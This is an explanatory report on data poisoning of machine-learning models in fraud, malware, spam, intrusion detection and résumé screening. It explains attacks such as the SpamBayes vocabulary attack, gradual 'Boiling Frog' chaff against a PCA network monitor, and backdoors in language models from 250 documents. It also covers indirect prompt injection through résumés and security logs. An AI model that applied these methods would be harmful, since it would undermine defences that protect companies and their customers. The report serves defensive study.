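# Data poisoning of the machine-learning models used in enterprise security and hiring

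## What data poisoning is and what it is not

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data so that the resulting model decides as the attacker wants. This report covers models that companies use for routine screening. Banks use them to flag fraudulent payments, and employers use them to rank job applicants. Security teams use them to detect malware, review code and decide which security alerts to investigate (alert triage). All of these models learn from records, many of them written by outsiders, including some of the people the models are meant to catch. The problem predates the current generation of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer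 worms.

### How a classifier learns

Most of these models are classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a few categories. A fraud classifier, for example, learns from records of past payments. Each record contains features of a payment, such as the amount, the country and the age of the account, and a label that marks the payment as fraud or legitimate. The training software scores the records, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) to reduce the total error. The software can't check the labels, so it treats a wrong label as correct and moves the parameters towards the wrong answer.

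The label source, meaning the person or system that assigns the label, therefore matters a great deal. It may be a person, such as a fraud investigator or a recruiter; an outside service, such as a set of antivirus products; or the model itself, if the company reuses the model's earlier verdicts as labels.

The finished model gives each new payment a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company picks a threshold above which it treats a payment as suspect. A lower threshold catches more fraud and holds up more honest customers. Two rates describe the bargain. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Here are invented counts for 10,000 payments:

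| | Model flags it | Model lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones so heavily that, even at this rate, 71 per cent of the 278 flagged payments are legitimate. An attacker who doubles the false positive rate lets no additional fraud through, but may still cause the company to switch the detector off.

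Fraudsters change their methods, so companies retrain their models on newer records. Many companies also adapt a language model they have bought by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Some companies use an ingestion filter to decide whether a new record may enter the training data for either process. Any record that passes the filter can alter the next version of the model. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, the attackers made their poisoned samples after the model's release and relied on the model continuing to be updated.

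### Evasion, prompt injection and other neighbours

Data poisoning alters a classifier's training data, and so changes the parameters the classifier learns. Evasion is a different attack, in which the attacker disguises an input so that an unaltered model misjudges it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) expresses poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker picks poison records P to minimise L(x, a; θ′), the model's loss on a chosen case x when the attacker's answer a is treated as correct. The inner problem is to find θ′, the parameters that best fit the clean data C and the poison P together. Evasion has no inner problem, since θ stays fixed and the attacker varies only x. In both kinds of attack, the attacker may first test inputs on a surrogate model, which the attacker has built to imitate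 the target.

Poisoning happens during training, and evasion happens only afterwards. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, identifies this as the basic difference between them and the reason poisoning can have lasting effects on the model. A poisoned model can go on misjudging after the attacker has left, whereas evasion leaves the model unchanged. Evasion is often crude, as in a case Vassilev and colleagues describe involving a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the model had marked as uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, but this did not change how the detector would score the next person's page.

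Prompt injection is text placed in a document that changes what a language model does while reading it, without changing the model. It works because the model receives its instructions and the document in the same stream of text. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes direct prompt injection, by the system's user, from indirect prompt injection, by a third party who controls something the model will read. The indirect form is the one that matters in hiring and security operations, where the user is a recruiter or analyst and a third party wrote the document.

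An attacker may also tamper with the weights directly. NIST calls this model poisoning and reports it mostly in federated learning, where many participants train a model jointly by sending updates to a central server, and in the supply chain, where a company takes a ready-made model from somebody else. If a supplier's model misbehaves, the finished weights may not show the buyer whether an attacker edited them or poisoned the training data. Vendors also use the term differently from NIST. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* uses "model poisoning" for malicious inputs to a model already in production, which in NIST's terms is a deployment-stage attack, not poisoning.

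Finally, data can be bad without being poisoned. In 2018 Amazon's face-recognition software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with criminals, although nobody had planted anything in its training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* gives the episode as an example of bias inherited from flawed or lopsided training data. A legal commentary that Mondaq published in 2026 classifies stale, unrepresentative or badly labelled records as a quality failure unless somebody manipulated them on purpose, because the investigation, the legal analysis and the repair all differ. The distinction is sound, but it depends on intent, which may not be detectable from the records. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes backdoors, one common kind of poisoning, from features that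 occur naturally in data.

### What the attacker wants

Attackers who poison data have one of three goals. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes them by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which the attacker wants it to keep getting right.

In an availability attack, the attacker poisons the data to cause errors across the whole range of inputs. In the payment example, recall might drop from 80 to 50 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals such an attack, though perhaps only after the company has deployed the model.

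A targeted attack changes the model's decisions on chosen cases and leaves its other decisions unchanged. Suppose a fraudster wants the model to miss two particular payments that the clean model would have caught. If the poisoning works, recall falls from 80 to 78 per cent, a change that a bank could easily mistake for ordinary weekly variation. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen cases that the poisoned model misjudges as intended. Here it is two out of two, or 100 per cent. The chosen cases can also form a group, such as all payments to one type of merchant.

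A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The model performs as before on payments without the trigger, so a test set of such payments would still show 80 per cent recall and 2 per cent false positives. The attacker must control both the training data and the later inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require both. This requirement is a weak obstacle in fraud or malware, where the same person may well write the record that trains the model and the file or payment that exploits it.

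Sources agree more on the ideas than on what to call them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, groups targeted attacks and backdoors together as integrity attacks, as NIST does. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a paper on software that interprets speech, treats poisoning as a subclass of backdoor attacks, while NIST treats backdoors as one kind of poisoning. NIST's own usage is not consistent. Its chapter on generative models gives an example of targeted poisoning that involves a trigger word, which amounts to a backdoor.

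*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) separates availability attacks from indiscriminate poisoning, although both lower a model's overall accuracy, and observes that existing availability attacks assume the attacker can alter every training record. Success under that assumption is little evidence that an outsider who can slip only a few records into a bank's data would also succeed.

The poisoning rate is the share of training records that are poisoned. It is the usual measure of how much an attacker must contribute, but it can mislead. ITPro reports on a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In that study, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the size of the training set. If this holds for other models, a low poisoning rate does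 not mean that a very large dataset is safe.

### Who controls the labels

The attacker's control over labels is separate from the attacker's goal. In label flipping, the attacker mislabels records, for instance by marking fraudulent payments as legitimate. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned record has a correct label, and the attacker does harm through the choice of features. For example, an attacker might submit harmless files that all contain an odd pattern. The label source correctly labels them harmless, the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of harmlessness, and the attacker later puts the pattern into malware. NIST's index lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity attacks, so the same method can serve either goal.

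Flipping labels is the easier method. Vassilev and colleagues explain that research on targeted attacks mostly assumes the attacker cannot set labels, because one who could would need only to insert several records with the desired label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records, but they pass a review that checks each record against its label.

NIST defines the clean-label setting a little differently, as one in which the attacker does not control the labels. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but they differ when an attacker has no access to the labels and can still fool the source that assigns them. If a company reuses its fraud model's verdicts as training labels, a fraudulent payment that gets past the model is labeled legitimate. By NIST's wording the fraudster did not control that label, but the record is not clean-label in the sense of having a correct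 label, and a reviewer with better information could spot the error.

### Three hard cases

An applicant hides a list of skills in a résumé, using white text on a white page. A screening program reads the file and ranks it higher, and the company then deletes it. This is not data poisoning, because no training took place and the model is the same for the next applicant. If the hidden text only makes the applicant look better qualified, it is evasion. If it is an instruction to a language model, it is indirect prompt injection. However, some companies may delete the file but keep the extracted skills and the outcome, and a later model can learn from those.

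If the company stores the same résumé and later uses it for training, the hidden words can alter the model's parameters, and their effect depends on the label. If the trick won an interview and the company treats an interview as a sign of quality, the model learns to associate those words with good candidates. If a recruiter noticed the trick and rejected the applicant, the model may learn the opposite. This is clearly data poisoning when the sender meant the file to influence later decisions. If the applicant only wanted to pass one screening, it is strictly an evasion attempt that left bad data behind. NIST's definition requires only that an adversary insert or modify training samples, so it could be read to cover both cases, while Mondaq's requires the aim of influencing the model. In both cases, the company has the same record to find and remove.

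Sources disagree on whether planting a false document in a store that a language model searches counts as data poisoning. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the attack happens when the model reads the document. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from a software-security non-profit, extends data poisoning to "embedding data", the numerical form into which software converts text, often to search it. The older entry, *LLM03*, was titled "Training Data Poisoning" and already included embedding. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* interprets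 the newer list as covering retrieval from external sources. Mondaq's commentary defines data poisoning as a training-stage attack but also counts retrieval data among the entry points.

The press uses the term "data poisoning" even more broadly. Microsoft (2026) coined "AI Recommendation Poisoning" for hidden instructions that plant a preference in an assistant's stored memory. ITPro covered it in its article on data poisoning, but the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks lists memory poisoning separately, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*.

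The broad usage has some merit, because a false document in a store can mislead many users over months, much as a poisoned model can. But the two need different repairs. Once the false document is deleted, the same model stops drawing on it at the next question, whereas deleting a poisoned training record doesn't remove what the model learned from it, which remains until somebody retrains or otherwise repairs the model. On the strict definition, therefore, the false document is prompt injection. It becomes data poisoning only if the attacker planted it so that it, or the answers it corrupted, would end up in the data for a later round of fine-tuning.

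## Where untrusted data enters these systems

Outsiders write many of the records that screening models learn from, usually just by using the service. A thief who pays with a stolen card adds a record to the same payment data as an honest customer does. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, gives the example of attackers who email victims to corrupt the data behind their spam filter. Makers of malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and they often get them from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload a program. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that attackers are among the uploaders.

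In security monitoring, intruders write some of the log data used to detect them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists log fields that a remote attacker can fill in without credentials, such as the requested web address or the username in a login attempt. Language models such as Microsoft Security Copilot now read these logs for analysts. Models that review code have learned largely from public repositories, where strangers write the files. In hiring, the untrusted data includes the résumés that applicants write. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, and names Greenhouse and Lever as other commercial systems that use AI to help filter applicants.

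Evidence of current use is strongest in finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58 per cent of surveyed firms had AI fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond. It gives no separate figure for code review, but 42 per cent of firms had fully deployed AI in software engineering as a whole.

| Function | Who writes the records | Who assigns the label | When the model retrains | Decision that follows | Evidence of use, 2025–26 |
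|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud detection | Customers and thieves | The model itself, with corrections from merchants | Daily at Stripe, as of 2021 | Block, allow or send to a reviewer | 58% of surveyed financial firms, pilots included (Garvey and colleagues) |
| Intrusion detection | Anyone who sends traffic to the network | Often the monitor itself, which counts unflagged traffic as normal | Often continuously | Raise an alert | No current figure |
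| Malware detection | Software makers and attackers | An outside pool of antivirus products | Periodically, on newly acquired files | Block a file before it runs | No current figure; common by 2020 (Severi and colleagues) |
| Email filtering | Any sender | The recipient, by marking or rescuing a message | Continuously in some systems | Deliver or divert | No current figure |
| Code review | Programmers, many of them strangers | The code's author or a reviewer | When a supplier or the company trains a new version | Flag or approve a change | 42% of surveyed financial firms, for all software engineering (Garvey and colleagues) |
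| Alert triage | Intruders, through log fields | The analyst who closes the alert | Only if someone fine-tunes it on past alerts | Dismiss, summarise or escalate | Microsoft Security Copilot and similar tools (Pandey and Bhujang) |
| Candidate screening | Applicants | The recruiter | Only if the employer or vendor trains on past outcomes | Rank or reject | hireEZ, Greenhouse, Lever (Zhang and colleagues) |

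Retraining schedules are the hardest information to find. Stripe, a payments company that sells a fraud detector called Radar, is an exception. In March 2021 Stripe advertised that it could retrain its models every day, including those customised for a single business. It had announced daily training and evaluation even earlier, in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Both statements are more than five years old, so the current schedule may differ.

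The decision column doesn't show that payments scoring just below the blocking threshold go through by default, which helps attackers. According to *Transaction risk prevention* in Stripe's documentation, Radar scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those that score 75 or more. It allows those that score 65 to 74, although some customers can send them to a human reviewer. An attacker can therefore get a fraudulent payment past the default block by changing the model just enough to lower the payment's score from 76 to 74, without making the payment look innocent.

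### What each label source lets an attacker do

When a model labels its own training data, an attacker has to evade the model before they can poison it. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a study of poisoning against bank-transfer screening, describes an attacker who can submit transfers from a victim's account but cannot control how the bank labels them. A fraudulent transfer is labeled legitimate only if the model misses it, so the attacker has to start close to the model's existing mistakes and move the boundary a little with each retraining. An intrusion monitor that learns "normal" from traffic that raised no alarm has the same weakness, even though nobody explicitly labels that traffic.

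An outside label source prevents attackers from mislabeling training data, provided that it labels accurately. In the malware pipeline that Severi and colleagues describe, a pool of antivirus products labels each uploaded file, and an attacker can't control them all. Attackers can't rely on their malware being labeled "harmless", so Severi and colleagues call the clean-label backdoor a practical necessity in this setting.

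If a person assigns the label, an attacker can persuade that person or become a labeler. An applicant can persuade a recruiter with an inflated résumé. A spammer can open an account with the victim's email provider and mark messages as any other recipient would. Merchants who use Stripe can refund a payment and report it as fraudulent, and the company's models learn from these reports, so a dishonest merchant can slightly influence what the models treat as fraud. Code gives the attacker the most direct control, because a language model learns from code by predicting what comes next in a file, and the file's author therefore writes both the input and the label.

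Many systems mix these sources. Merchants' reports and cardholders' complaints can correct a fraud model's verdicts. Stripe also alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments to measure its models and gather data for later ones. If this lets through some payments that Stripe would normally block, the company can see how they turned out without relying on its own verdict. An attacker gains less from fooling the model once when more of the labels come from such outcomes.

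### From one record to a changed decision

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of published attacks, cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. The usual argument is that outsiders can steer a model because they write the data it learns from, but six things have to happen for them to succeed.

1. The attacker's record gets into the company's data.
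2. The company, or its vendor, keeps the record for training.
3. The record receives a label that is useful to the attacker.
4. It carries enough weight to move the model.
5. The altered model passes the checks before deployment.
6. The attacker later benefits from the altered decisions.

The chance that the whole attack works is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each p is the probability of one condition given that the earlier ones hold. If each were 0.7, a figure used only for illustration, the product would be about 0.12. But an attacker who can submit thousands of records for free can tolerate a low chance of success for each one. Repetition helps against a filter that catches nine records in ten, but not against a rule that keeps all customer data out of training, because p₂ is then zero for every record.

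Outsiders can easily get data into most of these systems, although surveys can give the opposite impression. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) questioned 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that companies often restrict access to training data and that researchers assume attackers can alter unrealistically large shares of it. They note that most academic attacks would need access to more than 1 per cent of a company's data. This is a fair criticism of much of the research, but they looked mainly at access open to the public and concede that the real exposure may be larger. For example, a bank may truthfully answer that no outsider can open its training database, even though outsiders initiated many of the payments recorded in it.

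Models used for alert triage usually aren't trained on the logs they read. In the set-up that Pandey and Bhujang study, intruders use the logs for prompt injection, and nobody trains the model on them. If neither the vendor nor the customer trains on the customer's logs, hostile entries can't affect the next version of the model, however many there are. Poisoning becomes possible once a company fine-tunes a model on alerts that its analysts have closed.

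When a company buys its model, whether the model can be poisoned through the company's own data depends partly on the contract. Garvey and colleagues report that 63 per cent of surveyed financial firms use internal workflows built on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few suppliers train. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's account of AI in British finance, lists data use among the subjects now getting more attention in contract negotiations. A supplier's promise not to train on customer data protects confidentiality and also prevents poisoning through that data. Stripe's fraud service, by contrast, has to learn from customers' payments to be useful.

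Zhang and colleagues analysed two collections of résumés, one of which covers six and a half years of applications. They estimate that about 1 per cent of the résumés across both collections, or roughly 2,000 documents, contain hidden text meant to influence a screening system. These résumés can affect a later model only if somebody trains it on the archive without removing them first.

In payment fraud, the labels in the training data can work against the attacker. If the bank catches a fraudulent payment, it puts the account on hold, and a record of the attempt labelled as fraud would train the next model to recognise the method. A fraud the bank misses is labelled legitimate, which helps the attacker, but that label may be corrected once a customer complains or a merchant reports the payment. Paladini and colleagues assume that a victim is protected only when the bank's system flags a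 payment, because staff usually review only flagged ones. That leaves out customers who spot the fraud on a bank statement and phone the bank. A model that retrains every night may learn from a missed fraud weeks before anyone disputes it. Retraining on corrected records can later undo the damage, but the attacker will have had those weeks to exploit the model.

The weight a record carries is the most uncertain of the six, and laboratory results are a poor guide to it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that published success rates often depend on particular, sometimes unrealistic, choices of model architecture and training procedure. Severi and colleagues explain that even in a large dataset, a small group of poisoned files can shift a malware model's decision if few other files resemble them, or if the model is already unsure about files of that kind. Companies may also give recent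 records more weight. In a simulation by Paladini and colleagues, the attacker approximates a bank's weighting as w = 1 − t/k, where t is the record's age in hours and k is a constant, so a new record counts in full and one of age k/2 counts half. Newly added poison would then have an outsized effect, which would fade unless the attacker kept adding more.

Checks before deployment stop crude attacks more reliably than sophisticated attacks. Stripe monitors its models' recall and false positive rate, and an availability attack large enough to matter should change at least one of them. A backdoor can leave both unchanged because ordinary test cases don't contain its trigger.

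To profit from poisoning, the attacker must also still be around after the model is retrained. A card thief can come back later, and a malware author can put the trigger into the next program. Most job applicants can't wait, because the employer will have filled the vacancy by the time it has trained a new model on this year's résumés. Hidden text that influences the current model works immediately, so an ordinary applicant has little reason to prefer poisoning. An agency that submits candidates to the same employers every year has more reason to. Grosse and colleagues make the general point that attackers act only when an attack is worthwhile, and in hiring, hidden text is easier than poisoning and usually the better choice.

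### Poison that arrives with a supplier's model

A company may end up with a poisoned model even if it never collects a poisoned record. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, lists outsourcing training to an untrusted third party as one way poisoning can occur. Grosse and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the original training data or the fine-tuning data, or supply a model that already contains one. Most of the six conditions then arise at the supplier, where the buyer can't observe them.

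A buyer that adopts a dataset can inspect its records before training. A base model, which its maker has trained broadly for others to adapt, often comes without the records it was trained on. The buyer's fine-tuning might overwrite a planted rule or leave it intact. A model that someone else has already fine-tuned for fraud or résumé screening may start making decisions without any further training.

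Attackers who poison a public dataset often don't know where it will end up. To defraud a bank this way, they have to hope that a bank adopts the dataset or a model built on it. The trigger also has to be something that can occur in a payment. An attacker inside the supplier, or one who knows its customers, has a much easier task.

Surveys of financial firms give some idea of how many firms are exposed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third-party systems made up a third of all AI uses among the firms it surveyed with the Financial Conduct Authority. In the regulators' 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin, third parties accounted for 39 per cent of reported systems and 53 per cent of those that firms considered most important. The rise may be smaller than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents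 and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 firms. The figures measure dependence on suppliers, which this kind of poisoning requires, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

Dependence on outside data and services varies by industry. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are generally cautious and prefer to train malware models in-house or on rented hardware with software they control. In other industries, the least experienced companies may be the most exposed. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, companies with less mature AI work were more likely to use public data, and they are probably also less able to vet it.

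### One model serving many companies

When a vendor trains one model on data from many customers, each customer is also exposed to data from the others. Stripe says it trained its fraud detection on more than 70 trillion data points from its network, which processed US$1.9 trillion in payments in 2025. It says there is a 92 per cent chance that it has already seen a given card. A business can also buy a customised model, but Stripe builds it from the same network data combined with the business's own signals.

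Pooling data on this scale makes it harder to poison a model with a small number of false records. A few hundred might sway a model that a small shop trained on its own sales, but they would usually count for far less among trillions of data points. A fraud that one merchant reports can also help protect the others. But the effects of a successful attack are no longer confined to the company that let the false records in. A thief could build up a history of apparently legitimate payments at a careless merchant and then spend at a careful one. The careful merchant might not find the cause even if it inspected all of its own records.

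The same could happen to employers. One of the hireEZ collections that Zhang and colleagues studied pools 113,405 résumés from the applicant-tracking systems of several companies. If a vendor trained a ranking model on such a pool together with the hiring outcomes, recruiters at one company would influence who gets an interview at another. An applicant would also have more to gain from poisoning the model, since altering it through one application could help them at every other employer that uses it.

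A company that suspects such a model has been poisoned can't retrain it alone. It has to persuade the vendor to do so or switch to another vendor, and there may be few to choose from. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 survey of British finance, the three largest suppliers of models over the internet accounted for 54 per cent of firms' relationships with such suppliers. Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan.

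## Spam filters and network monitors: general damage and slow drift

Anyone who knows an email address can send messages that its spam filter may train on, so researchers took an early interest in poisoning these filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it periodically, for example weekly. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and everything the attacker sends enters the training data as spam.

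That last restriction rules out the obvious attack, which is to teach the filter that spam is harmless. Nelson and colleagues instead taught it that ordinary mail is spam. Users who keep losing real messages will probably turn the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements too.

### How genuine spam spoils a filter

SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of a / (a + b), where a is the share of training spam that contains the word and b is the share of legitimate training mail that contains it. The score ranges from 0 for a word that has appeared only in legitimate mail to 1 for a word that has appeared only in spam.

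Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. A rare word, such as a small supplier's name, appears in 2 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. The attacker then sends 20 spam messages containing the word. The share of spam containing it (a) rises to 20/1,020, or 0.0196, while the share of legitimate messages containing it (b) stays at 0.002. The score, a / (a + b), is now 0.0196 / 0.0216, or about 0.91. The table compares this with the score for a common word in the same 20 messages.

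| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000, then 20 of 1,020 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Common | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000, then 220 of 1,020 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The common word's score barely moves because it is already based on 600 earlier messages. SpamBayes also smooths its scores by mixing in a prior guess, which has the most effect on words that have appeared in few messages. If the guess is 0.5 and has the weight of one message, the rare word's score still rises from 0.17 to 0.89, so smoothing hardly protects it.

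Every label in this example is correct because the 20 messages really were spam, which makes this a clean-label attack. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), several of whom had worked on the SpamBayes study, describe the attack messages slightly differently in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They say a user would probably mark the messages as spam even if they advertised nothing.

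Raising the score of one rare word does little harm, because the word will seldom turn up again. But Huang and colleagues point out that most words are rare, and that a new message is quite likely to contain several of them. SpamBayes scores each word independently, so a single long message can raise thousands of scores at once. The filter combines up to 150 of the most telling words in a new message into an overall score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

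### One per cent of the messages

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around the archive of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on messages they had held back. Each attack message contained a very large vocabulary. With words taken from Usenet, a network of discussion forums, 101 attack messages in the training set (a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent) caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real email. The attack only marginally affected how the filter handled spam.

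The 1 per cent figure understates the attacker's share of the training text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2 per cent, the 204 Usenet messages held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole clean training set. Each message was therefore roughly 300 times as long as an average email. A length limit would have stopped these messages. Nelson and colleagues think an attacker could adapt to such a check, but they did not test how effective the attack would then be.

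In one test, the filter reset its own thresholds after each training. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the ranking of messages might still be usable even when the old thresholds are not. With the new thresholds, the filter never classed legitimate mail as spam, but at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent it marked almost all spam as "unsure", and users would have had to sort those messages by hand.

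### Blocking one particular email

The second attack in the study, which Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, aims to block a single legitimate message. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from a customer could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. Nelson and colleagues class this with availability attacks because it blocks legitimate mail, but by the definitions given earlier it is a targeted attack.

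The experiment used 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox. (The paper gives this as 16 per cent of the training messages, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.) When the attacker could guess only 30 per cent of the words in the target, the filter still changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets. In a smaller attack of 100 messages, with half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because, with only 20 targets, each email accounts for five percentage points.

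The focused attack is harder to notice than the general one. Users complain when a third of their mail disappears, but they won't notice a missing bid if they weren't expecting it. The focused attack also got past a check that Nelson and colleagues proposed. The check retrains the filter with and without each message and rejects any message that makes the filter perform worse, but this attack affects an email that has not yet arrived.

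These results are now historical. SpamBayes relied on word scores alone, but even in 2008 some filters, such as SpamAssassin, used a similar learner as one component among several. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described Gmail as combining a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques he did not disclose. The 36 per cent figure can't be applied to such a system. But the arithmetic of rare features still applies to any model that learns what a feature means from a handful of records.

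### False reports against Gmail

Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a small organisation's training data to contain spam labelled as legitimate, because its staff have no reason to sabotage their own filter. In a footnote, they added that webmail differs because many of its users may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose.

Bursztein, a researcher at Google, later reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the SpamBayes attack, these attempts depend on false labels and aim to get the spammers' own mail delivered rather than to block other people's mail.

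This is some of the best field evidence that attackers try to poison working security models, since it comes from the company under attack. But the account is brief, and Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts were involved, or whether any of the four campaigns changed what Gmail delivered. He calls them attempts, and they are better evidence of motive and persistence than of success.

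Bursztein advises limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. A spammer then has to use many accounts rather than send many reports from one. Accounts cost money, but he also describes busy black markets that sell them, and he attributes much of the demand to the spread of such limits.

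### Teaching a monitor a new normal

An intrusion monitor that learns from unflagged traffic can be poisoned gradually, just like a fraud model that labels its own data. The monitor has to keep relearning because normal traffic changes as a company grows, and a patient attacker can influence what it learns.

A network monitor might raise an alarm whenever traffic exceeds a limit, and reset that limit every week to 1.2 times the highest peak it accepted. If the limit starts at 100 units, an attacker who sends 600 in the first week sets off the alarm. But keeping traffic just under the limit each week raises it to 120, then 144, and after ten resets to about 619 (1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2), so a burst of 600 then passes. The attacker has to keep the extra traffic going, because the limit falls at the next reset if the peaks do. A fixed limit would prevent this, but it would also flag companies whose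 traffic grew past it for legitimate reasons.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied the same problem in a real detection method for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities. The attacker wants to send a flood of traffic across the network to overwhelm a victim, known as a denial-of-service attack, without being noticed. The study used data from Abilene, an American research network, which recorded traffic on 54 links every five minutes.

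The detector uses principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each five-minute record is a point with 54 coordinates, and four directions account for most of the variation between records. The detector treats variation along these four directions as normal. It splits each new record into a normal part and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold. A flood along one route changes the traffic in an unusual direction, so it usually leaves a large remainder.

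The attacker poisons the detector by sending extra traffic, known as chaff, along the route they plan to flood. If the amount of chaff varies enough, PCA treats variation along that route as normal, and the later flood leaves only a small remainder. The attacker needs control of a router, or of customers' machines, where the route enters the network, which is much harder to get than someone's email address.

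The poisoning rate is a poor measure of an attack on a network monitor. Huang and colleagues explain that a spammer can add whole records with any content, but a network attacker can only alter existing records to some degree, because each record covers a slice of time that also includes other people's traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore measured the average increase in traffic on the affected links.

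On clean data the detector missed 3.67 per cent of simulated floods. It missed 28 per cent after one week of chaff that raised average traffic by 10 per cent, added by an attacker who could see only the traffic on the link where the chaff went in. With the same increase in traffic, an attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link raised the miss rate to 38 per cent, but Rubinstein and colleagues included that case only to find the limits of the method. The detector still caught most floods at the 28 per cent miss rate. An attacker can try again five minutes later, though each detected flood raises an alarm.

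The attack worked better when done gradually. In this version, which Rubinstein and colleagues named "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the poisoned links' average traffic by a constant factor each week. Each week, the detector discarded the records it had flagged from the previous week and retrained on the rest.

| Poisoning | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% more traffic | 28% |
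| Three weeks, growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, growing 15% a week | Over 70% |

The attacker would have needed about 18 per cent more traffic to reach 50 per cent in a single week. Discarding flagged records gave little protection because the detector that flagged them was itself under attack. It rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff on the slower schedules. On the 15 per cent schedule it rejected more at first, but the rate fell to about the same level after a month of poisoning.

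The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic because the real six-month record changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently, even without an attack. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for the detector, so failing there is strong evidence against it. That is a fair argument about the method's weakness, but the three-week timetable may not hold on a real network, where ordinary changes would disrupt the attacker's plan as well as the detector.

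### A detector that is harder to move

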